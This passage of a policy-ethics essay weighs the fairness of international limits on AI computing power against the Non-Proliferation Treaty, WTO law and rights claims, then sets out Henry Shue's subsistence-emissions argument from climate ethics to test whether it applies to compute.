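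Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments write safeguards into any law that controls computing power, including public comment, court review, internal inspectors and public reports. Regulators would also reconsider their thresholds at least once a year, since a chip that was worth controlling may soon be on open sale. The yearly review would also help foreign buyers, but most of the other safeguards are meant for people inside the country that makes the rules.

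Kumar then raises an objection to the whole proposal. Principled criteria would still sort countries into groups, and the technologically advanced countries would have the most influence over which criteria counted as principled. For example, a rule might let countries import AI chips only if they had a competent AI regulator. Germany could set one up fairly quickly, but Malawi might not have enough engineers to staff one, in which case a safety rule would exclude it for being poor.

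This is a good reason to choose criteria carefully, but a weak reason to have no criteria. A rule could depend on how many chips a buyer wants and whether inspectors can visit the site where they are kept. A Malawian university could then qualify for a small order even if Malawi had no national regulator. Countries have less reason to complain if they know why they are in a group and can afford the steps needed to leave it.

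Kumar replies that shared rules can be better than imposed ones without being perfectly just. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom, which did not include the targeted countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, has more members, including Russia, and publishes its lists of controlled goods. But its decisions require consensus, and since invading Ukraine in 2022 Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips. The United States has therefore imposed such controls without the group's agreement.

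### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main example of an unequal limit that most countries have accepted. It has 191 parties. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties join as states without nuclear weapons.

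The bargain is in four articles:

- **Article I:** The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them.
- **Article II:** The other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- **Article IV:** Every member has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to share equipment and knowledge agree to do so, with regard for the needs of developing countries.
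- **Article VI:** All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament.

States without nuclear weapons helped write these terms. A committee of eighteen countries, eight of them outside the Cold War alliances, negotiated the treaty. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the two governments added Article VI after Mexico and others pressed for it.

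The promises are not equally easy to enforce. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons to check that they are not building them. The disarmament promise in Article VI has no deadline, numerical target or inspectors. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as hold them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 bombs, later sued Britain and other nuclear-armed states, but the court dismissed the cases in 2016 without deciding whether any state had broken that duty. The number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but all five nuclear-weapon states still have them.

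#### India's complaint of nuclear apartheid

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Jaswant Singh, soon to become its foreign minister, defended its 1998 nuclear tests in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He objected that the treaty let five countries rely on nuclear weapons for their security and forbade everyone else to do the same. China and India were permanently in different legal classes only because China first tested a bomb in 1964 and India in 1974. India had long said it wanted disarmament to apply to everyone.

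An unequal treaty may still benefit the countries with fewer rights. A country that gives up nuclear weapons is safer when its neighbours do the same, and most countries are probably safer with a few nuclear powers than with fifty. This is a good reason to join, but it does not excuse the vagueness of Article VI. The nuclear-weapon states could have accepted a timetable and inspections of their own without weakening anyone else's promise.

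India also faced milder consequences for refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty than one might expect. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual requirement of full inspections, which let India buy civilian nuclear technology while keeping its weapons. Countries that had given up weapons in return for that technology had reason to doubt that they had gained much by signing.

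A training cap could create a similar division between countries that had trained large models before it and countries that had not. The NPT precedent suggests that countries without such models should ask for more than a general promise to share. They could insist on specific amounts and dates, and on a right to leave if the other countries did not meet them.

#### The fuel bank

Article IV leaves a practical problem. Nuclear power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, but the centrifuges that make this fuel can also enrich uranium to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Other countries therefore worry when a state builds its own enrichment plant, but a state that relies on imported fuel worries that a foreign government will cut off its supply.

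The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to ease both worries. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. Governments and a private foundation contributed about $150 million to set it up. A state can buy from it if its normal supply has failed for exceptional reasons and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. The state must have an inspection agreement with the IAEA and a clean record, and must pay the market price, but it does not have to give up its right to enrich uranium.

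An AI equivalent of the nuclear fuel bank could guarantee access to a strong model, or to computing power for running one, when a supplier withdrew its service for political reasons. Countries would have less need to train their own models. This would have helped a hospital abroad that depended on one of the Anthropic models withdrawn under American export law in June 2026. But an AI version would do little for a country without reliable electricity, just as the fuel bank does nothing for a country without a reactor. The stock would also need frequent replacement because chips, unlike uranium, become outdated within a few years.

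### How far computing power resembles uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. A chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant, and data to uranium. Both processes are long and expensive, and both can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Inspectors can measure a state's progress by how enriched its uranium is or how many operations its training run has used. The supply chain for AI chips is even more concentrated than the one for nuclear items. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

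But computing power is harder to track than uranium, because chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. Trained models are also easy to copy, and anyone who obtains a model's parameters can skip the training, whereas a bomb design is of little use without the uranium. The computing power needed for a given level of ability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little over time.

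These differences also affect what a fair bargain would look like. Low-enriched fuel cannot explode, so suppliers can provide it without providing a weapon. Chips have no equivalent safe grade, since the H100s in a hospital's server are the same as those in a frontier training run. A limit would have to distinguish them by number or by use. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, exempts groups of up to sixteen H100s. But copying a model costs almost nothing, so suppliers could share the benefits of AI far more cheaply than those of nuclear power, provided the model is safe to share.

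A country also gives up more under a limit on AI than under a limit on nuclear weapons. A state without nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy, because the weapons have no civilian use. Sastry and colleagues note that highly capable models have a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium. A country that cannot train such models may lose an industry as well as a weapon. The countries that keep the strongest models would therefore owe it more in return than the nuclear-weapon states promised in 1968.

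#### Belfield's nuclear model for AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions based on the nuclear precedent. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, inspect large data centres and promote research, access and the sharing of benefits. The last task is copied from the IAEA's statute, which requires the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy as well as prevent its military use.

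A separate Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not meet the standards, but could reconsider if the country later complied. The rule would cover fewer than one in 100 high-end chips and a very small share of all computer chips.

Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this an unfair division between states allowed to have a dangerous technology and states that are not, as they do with the NPT. Belfield replies that the United States already restricts chips across the world, and that an agreement would at least give excluded countries a way in. That is an improvement on an embargo with no way out, but less so for Brazil or Kenya, which could face a new condition on large orders. A poor country might also need foreign help to meet the standards.

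The plan would also leave the most important work to a few countries. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies carry out frontier training together, and thinks the agency would more likely begin without China. Belfield's steps for building the agency cover testing, standards, monitoring and, in the long term, inspections, but none specifies how much access other countries would get.

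### A council of two

Scher and colleagues also borrow from the NPT, but they give most countries less say than the nuclear agreements do. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would run their agreement. It would set policy and the budget, approve surprise inspections, and appoint and dismiss the head of the technical body. Every new decision would need both members' consent, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. The council could invite other countries to its debates and show them sensitive information, but those countries would have no vote.

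The council could expand. Scher and colleagues expect countries to negotiate over seats according to their bargaining power, which a country without chips, chip factories or a strong army would lack.

They compare the council to the IAEA's board of governors, which oversees the nuclear inspectors and has 35 members. The agency's member states elect 22, with seats reserved for each region, and the board chooses the other 13, mainly from countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board decides by vote, and no member has a veto. Kumar complains that the nuclear-armed states always have seats, but Nigeria and Indonesia can also win seats and help outvote them.

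| | NPT and IAEA | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the leading states accept | They may not spread nuclear weapons, but keep their own and promise to negotiate | They may not carry out large new training runs, but keep their existing models |
| What other states accept | They may not have nuclear weapons | They may not carry out large training runs |
| What other states get in return | A right to peaceful technology and a promise of help with it | Permission to buy chips and use existing models |
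| Who runs the agreement | A board of 35, most of them elected | The United States and China, at first |
| Who can block a decision | No single state | Either of the two |

The draft's prohibitions are fairer than the NPT's, because the United States and China would have to stop the activity they forbid to others. However, its way of making decisions is less fair than the NPT's.

#### Few members or few vetoes

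Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for keeping the council small. The agreement could not work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to let other countries overrule it on a matter of survival. New methods could also make the limits unsafe within weeks. The head of the technical body could therefore change a training threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible".

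A rough calculation shows that the number of vetoes matters more for passing a change than the number of members. Suppose each country would accept a change with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. If every country had a veto, two countries would both agree 90% of the time, fifteen would all agree 46% of the time, and 193 would all agree about once in 20,000 attempts. But if 35 countries decided by a two-thirds majority, the change would pass almost every time. Real governments follow their allies and trade votes, so the exact figures mean little, but a council could add members without becoming much slower if it didn't give each of them a veto.

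A council of two could also be slow, since it would stop working whenever the United States and China fell out. Both members would have their own interests in the matters they decided. For example, they could limit the world's production of AI chips when they already own most of the existing ones. Even if they acted in good faith, they would hear little about how a chip shortage affected hospitals in Kenya.

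One compromise would be to leave emergency decisions to the United States and China and give other countries a vote on lasting rules. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a precedent. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States and China could keep their vetoes, but they could not permanently lower the training cap or the supply of chips against the wishes of most developing countries. The drawback is that, once the thirty days had passed, those countries could block a necessary change.

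### What international law offers

Until such an agreement exists, a country that objects to American controls has to rely on general international law. The WTO's agreement on trade in goods forbids most export bans and quotas. But Article XXI lets a member take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests during a war or another emergency in international relations. The United States maintains that each member decides for itself whether this exception applies.

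A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods from Ukraine. It held that a panel may check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure could plausibly protect the interest the government names. This still leaves governments a lot of freedom. According to Kumar, no panel has yet ruled on AI chips.

The 2019 panel counted armed conflict and general instability in or around a state as emergencies. The United States could therefore defend its embargo on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, though it might struggle to explain how refusing a clinic sixteen chips protects American security. Brazil would have a stronger case because it is at peace. The United States would have to justify the licence requirement there by citing its tensions with China and the risk of smuggling.

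Even a country that won a WTO case might get nothing, because the losing side can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members, so an appeal leaves the ruling without force. The United States made such an appeal in 2023, after panels had ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Some countries on the embargo list, such as North Korea and Eritrea, don't belong to the WTO.

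#### The right to development

The UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development recognised a right of every person and all peoples to take part in and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. The United States cast the only vote against the declaration, which is not a binding treaty. Kumar also derives the right from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter, and argues that it means little if one government can ration the infrastructure that modern development requires.

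Sovereign equality is an awkward basis for a claim to American chips, because it also entitles the United States to decide what leaves its territory, as Kumar accepts. It better supports a complaint about American controls on chip sales between other countries, such as Malaysia and Thailand, whose governments can say that requiring American permission intrudes on their right to regulate their own trade.

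#### The right to share in scientific progress

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes everyone's right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. A binding treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, contains a similar right and recognises the value of international cooperation in science. China has ratified this covenant, but the United States has only signed it. A Haitian student could therefore invoke the covenant more easily against China's proposed export controls than against the American ones.

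This right belongs to people, so it fits the case of a patient or a researcher better than that of a government that wants a prestigious data centre. It also concerns the benefits of science, so access to a good model might satisfy it without permission to train one. A UN committee monitors the covenant but cannot make a government export anything, so the right is more useful as an argument in negotiations than as a legal remedy.

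### What the new forums have given excluded countries

In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly had created the Dialogue by consensus, and every member state could attend. Nearly 170 did, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Earlier talks had mostly taken place in smaller groups such as the G7. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, as Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) explains.

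The Dialogue did let poorer countries influence the agenda. Before the meeting, the organisers asked participants to rank their priorities. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, infrastructure and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. Access to AI was also the most promising common theme in governments' statements, according to EJIL: Talk!, though governments were divided over human rights. The statement by the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, and China did not mention human rights.

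The co-chairs' summary, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces in part, lists computing power among the gaps that determine which countries can develop and govern AI. It calls for sustained investment and access to technology, but specifies no amounts and assigns no duties. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, had asked for funded commitments with measurable progress (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026*). Governments were still discussing a UN fund for AI.

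Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects that the meeting treated more access to AI as desirable in itself and paid too little attention to who profits when a risky technology spreads. This is a fair warning about what countries should ask for, but it does not justify another government's refusal to let them choose.

Countries affected by chip controls could thus voice their concerns at the Dialogue, but it did not review any decisions. The United States, whose decisions matter most to them, took part only at working level. Tanner and colleagues summarise a later discussion in which some participants still saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

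Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. It will be an independent body based in Shanghai, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. It is meant to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The founders include ten African countries, according to the news site Arab48. They also include Brazil and Indonesia, two of the five countries for which the United States now requires chip licences because of smuggling.

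The new organisation's aims, as Xinhua reports them, do not include supplying chips or computing power. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that the day after the signing, China's president, Xi Jinping, offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars. The offer came from China rather than the new organisation. China is short of advanced chips, so it could not easily offer many. Xi also spoke against stretching the idea of national security in AI, but three months later China proposed export controls of its own.

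A seat in China's Shanghai organisation may still help a country bargain with the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, in June 2026. In July it became a founding member of the Chinese organisation. Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want. A country with less to offer would find it harder to play one against the other.

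## The subsistence argument in energy and climate ethics

A country without bargaining power can still appeal to need. The best-developed argument from need comes from climate ethics, where a worldwide limit would also bind people who did little to create the danger. Since the early 1990s, the American philosopher Henry Shue has argued that a limit on greenhouse gases must not deprive the poorest people of what they live on. Whether his argument could also justify protecting access to computing power depends on its assumptions.

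### How a market in permits can cut off the poor

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits greenhouse gases by issuing a fixed number of emission permits that companies can trade. Economists like it because emissions then fall wherever it costs least to reduce them. In *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993), Shue objected that a cut may be cheap only because the people who would bear it are poor. Cutting wherever it is cheapest ignores whether emissions come from growing food and heating homes or from trivial pleasures. In *Meeting human need under ecological constraints*, Hayward (2019) traces the idea to two Indian environmentalists, Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, who asked in 1991 whether methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field should count the same as carbon dioxide from a large Western car.

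Suppose a household can spend $50 a year on kerosene for its lamps, at $1 a litre. Burning a litre releases about 2.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a permit price of $100 a tonne raises the price to $1.25 and cuts what the household can buy from 50 litres to 40. A traveller whose flight emits a tonne pays $100 more and still flies. The household loses a fifth of its light, which frees 25 kilograms of emissions for someone richer. Wooders and Zissimos reach a similar result with an economic model in *The efficiency, equity and politics of emissions permit trading*. They find that permit trading produces an overall gain but may hurt poorer countries by making some activities unaffordable for them.

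One remedy is to return the revenue to everyone in equal shares. The world emits about 4.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person from energy, so at $100 a tonne each person would receive $460. A household of five that had paid $10 extra for its kerosene would receive $2,300, leaving it far better off than without the permit market. So a market does not have to price poor people out of energy, but it will if nobody guarantees the payment, and no existing institution could collect the revenue worldwide and share it out. *Why a uniform carbon tax is unjust* (2024) adds that even with equal payments, the very rich could afford to go on emitting as before.

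### Subsistence as a basic right

In *Basic Rights* (1980), Shue had argued that subsistence is a basic right, meaning one that people must have to enjoy any other right. Physical security is an obvious example, since people cannot use a right to hold meetings if thugs may beat them for attending. Shue argues that the same is true of subsistence, because workers whose employer can cut off their food are no freer to attend a meeting than workers whom the employer can have beaten. The right to subsistence covers clean air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Other people have duties to avoid depriving anyone of these things, to protect people from being deprived of them, and to help those who have been.

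Shue has said that nobody has a human right to emit greenhouse gases as such, according to a University of Edinburgh political theory seminar that discussed a draft of his later work (PTRG, 2017). But where people can subsist only by emitting, they should have a legal right to do so, or enough help to escape poverty without emitting much.

Shue says in *Global environment and international inequality* (1999) that people should have enough for a decent chance of a reasonably healthy and active life of roughly normal length. This is a little more than they need to survive, and includes clothes they can wear in public without embarrassment.

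Shue uses the example of three people who must share an expense to show that charging everyone the same rate looks fair only if this minimum is ignored. Their annual incomes are $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third of their income, the poorest pays only $300 but is left with $600, which is too little to live on. The richest pays $3,000, and could also pay the poorest person's $300 and still have $5,700.

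### The argument in numbered premises

The following version of Shue's argument draws on several of his works. The premises refer to "a resource" because the argument's form does not restrict it to fossil fuels.

1. Everyone has a basic right to subsistence.
2. Some people cannot secure subsistence without a certain resource, and they can afford no substitute for it.
3. Total use of the resource must stay below a limit that nobody can safely raise, so what one person uses is no longer available to others.
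4. Other people use the resource for luxuries, and could give up enough of them to keep the total below the limit.
5. Without special protection, the limit will deprive the people in premise 2 of the resource.
6. It is unfair to make some people give up necessities so that others can keep luxuries.

Therefore whoever imposes the limit must guarantee those people enough of the resource, or an affordable substitute, and must cut luxury uses first.

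Shue (1994), in *After You*, defends the third premise by comparing kinds of supply. People can increase the supply of paper by planting trees, and sunlight is practically unlimited. But the atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of carbon dioxide without warming the planet, and no amount of money changes that by much. Anyone who takes more than a fair share therefore takes it from someone else, which wrongs that person even before there is a treaty. Shue could conclude that rich countries had exceeded their fair share without defining it precisely. In figures he cites from the early 1990s, industrialised countries emitted 11.9 tons of carbon dioxide per person per year, and developing countries 1.1 tons.

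Shue concludes that rich countries should unconditionally stop taking the excess. They cannot make stopping part of a bargain, any more than a bully can ask for payment to stop bullying.

The sixth premise can rest on a negative duty or a positive one. Shue thinks the negative duty not to interfere with other people's efforts to secure a minimum clearly extends to strangers in other countries, and that duty alone rules out a treaty that takes necessities from people who have too little. Many people deny that they also have a positive duty to help foreigners reach that minimum.

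Shue has an answer for rich countries that deny a general duty to help poor ones. If the rich have no such duty, the poor have no general duty to help the rich with global warming either. Asking the poor to help for nothing is like asking a starving man to stop looking for food and repair your roof. If rich countries want poor ones to cooperate, the least they can offer is a guarantee of basic needs. This argument works well as long as the rich need the cooperation of the poor. It doesn't protect people whose cooperation nobody needs, who still have to rely on a duty to help them.

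The lawyers Eric Posner and David Weisbach accept that poverty and climate change are both serious, but see no principle of justice that requires governments to solve them together. Shue (2013), in *Climate Hope*, replies that the two are inseparable while development depends on cheap fossil fuel, because making the fuel more expensive worsens poverty and making it plentiful worsens warming. He proposes a worldwide cap combined with large subsidies for clean energy, so that poor people can buy that instead.

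### How much energy is enough

The World Bank, the International Energy Agency (IEA) and other bodies that track the UN's energy goal counted 666 million people without electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The IEA's own count for 2024 was about 730 million. Around two billion people cook with wood, charcoal or other fuels that fill their homes with smoke.

An electricity connection alone may provide very little. For years the IEA counted people as having access if they could use 50 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year in the countryside or 100 in a city. The Energy for Growth Hub, an American research group, thinks this is far too low and has proposed a "Modern Energy Minimum" of 1,000 kWh per person a year. About 300 kWh would be used at home, enough for lights, a fan and an efficient refrigerator. The other 700 would power the farms, factories, shops and hospitals that people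 depend on for work and care. The average American uses more than 12,000 kWh a year.

Other researchers start from a list of things that a decent life requires, such as housing, food, health care, schooling and transport, and calculate the energy needed to provide them. Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the whole world could live decently in 2050 on about 15 gigajoules per person a year (about 4,200 kWh), including fuel for heating and transport as well as electricity. That is less than a third of what the average person uses now. The researchers assumed very efficient buildings and vehicles and little inequality, so a poor country with old buses and badly insulated houses would need more.

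These figures help to test the fourth premise. If everyone without electricity in 2023 received 1,000 kWh a year from gas-fired power stations, at roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per 1,000 kWh, the world would emit about 270 million tonnes more, or 0.7% of its carbon dioxide from energy. Coal would add a little under 2%. Many more people have a connection but use far less than 1,000 kWh, so meeting everyone's needs would add more emissions. Even so, cuts in luxury uses could easily make room for a first supply of electricity.

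### Greenhouse Development Rights

In 2008 Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues turned the distinction between subsistence and luxury into a formula for dividing the cost of climate policy, which they called Greenhouse Development Rights. The formula ignores all income below $7,500 a year in purchasing power, about $20 a day. They set this threshold well above extreme poverty because they reasoned that people tend to suffer from hunger, early death and poor schooling until their income reaches about $16 a day, and they added 25% to be safe.

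A country's capacity to pay is the total income of its residents above the threshold. Its responsibility is its total emissions since 1990, leaving out those that correspond to spending below the threshold. The formula gives the two equal weight:

share of the cost = ½ (share of world capacity) + ½ (share of world responsibility).

The Greenhouse Development Rights formula counts each person's income separately, so a poor country can still owe something. Suppose 90 million people in a country earn $3,000 each and 10 million earn $23,000 each. The average income is $5,000, which is below the formula's $7,500 threshold, so a rule based on averages would exempt everyone. Under the formula, the richer group has $15,500 a head above the threshold and the poorer group adds nothing, which gives the country a capacity of $155 billion.

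The 2008 proposal estimated the following shares for 2010.

| | Share of world population | Share of capacity | Share of responsibility | Share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
| European Union | 7.3% | 28.8% | 22.6% | 25.7% |
| China | 19.7% | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.5% |
| India | 17.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Least developed countries | 11.7% | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

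China's share would be much larger today, since its incomes and emissions have both risen steeply. The United States could not have met its share by cutting emissions at home, and would have had to pay for cuts elsewhere.

A later version, the Climate Equity Reference Framework, lets users choose the threshold and the starting year. McKinnon (2019), in *Climate justice in the endgame for two degrees*, explains that under it rich countries must reduce their luxury emissions and finance renewable energy in countries below the threshold. Governments have never adopted the framework. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target, and EcoEquity's *A Fossil Fuel Phaseout?* points out that countries had no agreed way to calculate fair national shares. Shue and others can use the framework to judge those targets, but they cannot enforce it.

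### The dispute over fossil-fuel finance

At the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, more than thirty countries and several public banks promised to stop financing most new fossil-fuel projects abroad by the end of 2022. Their promise did not cover projects at home. Nigeria's vice-president, Yemi Osinbajo, had already objected to such policies in *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that African countries needed gas to steady their power grids and replace wood in kitchens, and had contributed very little to global warming. The policy looked worse after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, when European governments that had lost Russian gas sought new supplies in Africa. Germany's chancellor discussed a gas project with Senegal that May.

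The subsistence argument supports Osinbajo on only some projects. A power station that brings electricity to a town without it serves subsistence. A terminal that liquefies gas for customers in Europe and Asia mostly doesn't, although the government may spend its income from the terminal on schools. In March 2025 a US government bank approved a $4.7 billion loan for a gas project in Mozambique that is mainly for export. Mozambicans' poverty is a much weaker reason for that loan than for one that would bring electricity to their homes.

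Refusing a loan also differs from forbidding a project, since the country may borrow elsewhere. But poor countries often have few other lenders, and clean energy depends heavily on loans because nearly all of its cost comes at the start. Suppose the owner of a solar plant borrows its full cost of $1 million and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over 25 years. The owner pays about $71,000 a year at 5% interest and about $155,000 at 15%, which more than doubles the price of the electricity. A rich country that refuses to finance gas would respect the subsistence argument if it offered cheap loans for solar power and solar power could do the same job. If it offers nothing instead, it asks people without electricity to wait while its own citizens continue to burn gas.

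### Where subsistence ends and luxury begins

A bus ride to look for work meets a subsistence need and a weekend trip by private jet is a luxury, but a flight to a brother's wedding is harder to classify. The flight is not a necessity if vital interests include only survival and health, but on a broader view, a decent life includes attending major family events. Circumstances also matter, since a nurse may need a car in a town without buses but not in a city with good trains.

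Participants at the Edinburgh seminar raised this difficulty with Shue. He had already answered it in *After You* with a comparison to ball games, where a ball that lands among the spectators is clearly out, even if one that lands near the line is hard to judge. A policy could protect the clear necessities, start with the clear luxuries, and postpone the argument about weddings. *Why a uniform carbon tax is unjust* offers a test for luxuries, under which an activity is wasteful if the person could serve the same purpose with far lower emissions and lose little that matters in life. Flying by private jet is wasteful by this test because the jet's owner could take a train or an ordinary flight.

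This is a good answer if cutting the clear luxuries is enough. If it isn't, most of the remaining cuts will come from ordinary driving, heating and eating meat. Shue's two categories give little guidance on these activities, because they aren't frivolous but people don't need them in their present amounts.

Calling a use of energy a necessity does not settle who should pay for the damage it causes. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker did nothing wrong, but should compensate the owner if able to. Similarly, a well-off Norwegian who has to heat a house in winter may be entitled to the energy and still owe something for the damage. A family with one kerosene lamp would have to give up other necessities to pay, so it owes nothing.

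### Persons and their governments

Shue holds that the needs of individual people ultimately matter, but governments negotiate treaties and receive the permits. A government could claim permits on behalf of poor villagers and then give them to a cement company owned by a relative of the president. Rich citizens could also escape limits on their own emissions because their country's average income is low, even though many of them may fly and drive as much as Americans do.

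Greenhouse Development Rights deals with the second problem by counting individual incomes, but it doesn't solve the first. It charges the government, which could raise the money by taxing kerosene. In *The limit of climate justice*, McLaughlin (2020) thinks that an exemption from the costs of climate policy should ideally protect individuals, but acknowledges that climate policy mostly addresses states. A treaty could partly address this by making a government's extra permits depend on evidence that poor households receive energy. Governments tend to resent such conditions, but they have a weak case for refusing them if their claim to the permits rests on the needs of those households.

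In *Climate Change, Distributive Justice, and “Pre-Institutional” Limits on Resource Appropriation*, Hickey complains that Shue and others often leave unclear what individuals owe before governments have agreed on anything. Drawing on Locke and Kant, Hickey argues that nobody owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, and that everyone has a claim to what they need to preserve themselves and run their own lives. Hickey concludes that people who use more than a justifiable share already have a duty to cut back.

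### When subsistence emissions also do harm

When Shue first wrote, the rich could still have left room for poor people's emissions by promptly cutting their own. They didn't, and people can now emit very little more without causing dangerous warming. McLaughlin argues that this undermines Shue's version of the argument. Emissions by poor people now add to a harm that falls heavily on other poor people, so it is no longer enough to weigh one person's necessities against another's luxuries.

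McLaughlin would keep the protection for a different reason. People below a minimal threshold should be exempt from the costs of climate policy, even though their emissions do some harm. The rich could still prevent that harm from growing much worse, at fairly little cost. If they choose not to, they cannot fairly ask people without electricity to make up for it.

### From emissions to energy

By 2019 the prices of solar and wind power had fallen much faster than almost anyone had expected. In *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* (2019), Shue recalls that he originally distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. Because clean energy can now be made just as affordable, he applies the distinction to energy instead.

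A family that can get affordable power from solar panels has no claim to burn kerosene, because premise 2 is no longer true of kerosene, though it is still true of energy. Premise 3 also weakens, since sunlight is not scarce in the way that room in the atmosphere for emissions is, and a rich household with solar panels takes no light from a poor one. The poor then have less reason to demand that the rich use less energy and more reason to demand help paying for panels, batteries and power lines. That demand depends more on a duty to assist than on the duty not to deprive, which still applies if a government bans kerosene before the family can get another source of energy.

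According to PTRG, Shue gives two reasons for keeping the older distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions. First, the change to clean energy isn't complete, so governments still have to decide who may emit what. Second, some remedies for climate change could threaten subsistence. Many official scenarios rely on growing crops for fuel and burying the carbon dioxide from burning them. Shue estimates that this could take land one to two times the area of India, and asks whose land and water it would use. Every year of delay in cutting luxury emissions makes such schemes more likely.

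The *British Journal of Politics and International Relations* published Shue's article with replies by four scholars. In *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present*, McLaughlin (2019) asked whether the distinction could still explain why poor people should not pay for climate policy. In *The unavoidability of justice*, Falkner (2019) examined how far claims of justice had shaped the UN's climate agreements from Kyoto in 1997 to Paris.

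Hayward doubts that falling prices are such good news. Scientists have identified nine ways in which people are putting pressure on the planet, and relieving one may worsen another. Loss of genetic diversity and pollution by nitrogen and phosphorus may be even more urgent than climate change. A low price can also leave out harms, such as the loss of land by people whom an energy project displaces. Hayward also worries that Shue works within market institutions that were never meant to serve the poor. When Shue tells the rich to "make room", Hayward takes this to mean using less of the planet rather than trying to create more room.

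The warning about land is strong, and Shue largely shares it. The doubt about prices is less convincing for a village without electricity, because cheaper panels help the people there whatever is wrong with an energy company's accounts. But Hayward's point about other limits suggests that energy could become scarce again if the land and materials for producing it ran short. Premise 3 would then apply to land and materials.

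McKinnon agrees with Shue and points to another threat. Some scientists want to study whether spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Models suggest that the spraying could disrupt the monsoons in Asia and Africa and cause drought in the Sahel, where many people live by farming. Supporters reply that choosing carefully when and where to spray would reduce the harm. McKinnon distrusts any plan that lets rich governments weigh their own luxuries against other people's harvests, because those governments have consistently put their luxuries first.

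## Whether the subsistence argument carries over to computing power

Shue's argument refers to "a resource", so one can replace fossil fuel with computing power and see which premises remain true. The first premise, that everyone has a basic right to subsistence, is unaffected because it doesn't mention the resource. The others are partly true of using AI models, occasionally true of adapting them, and mostly false of training frontier models.

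### Whether anyone needs AI for a decent life

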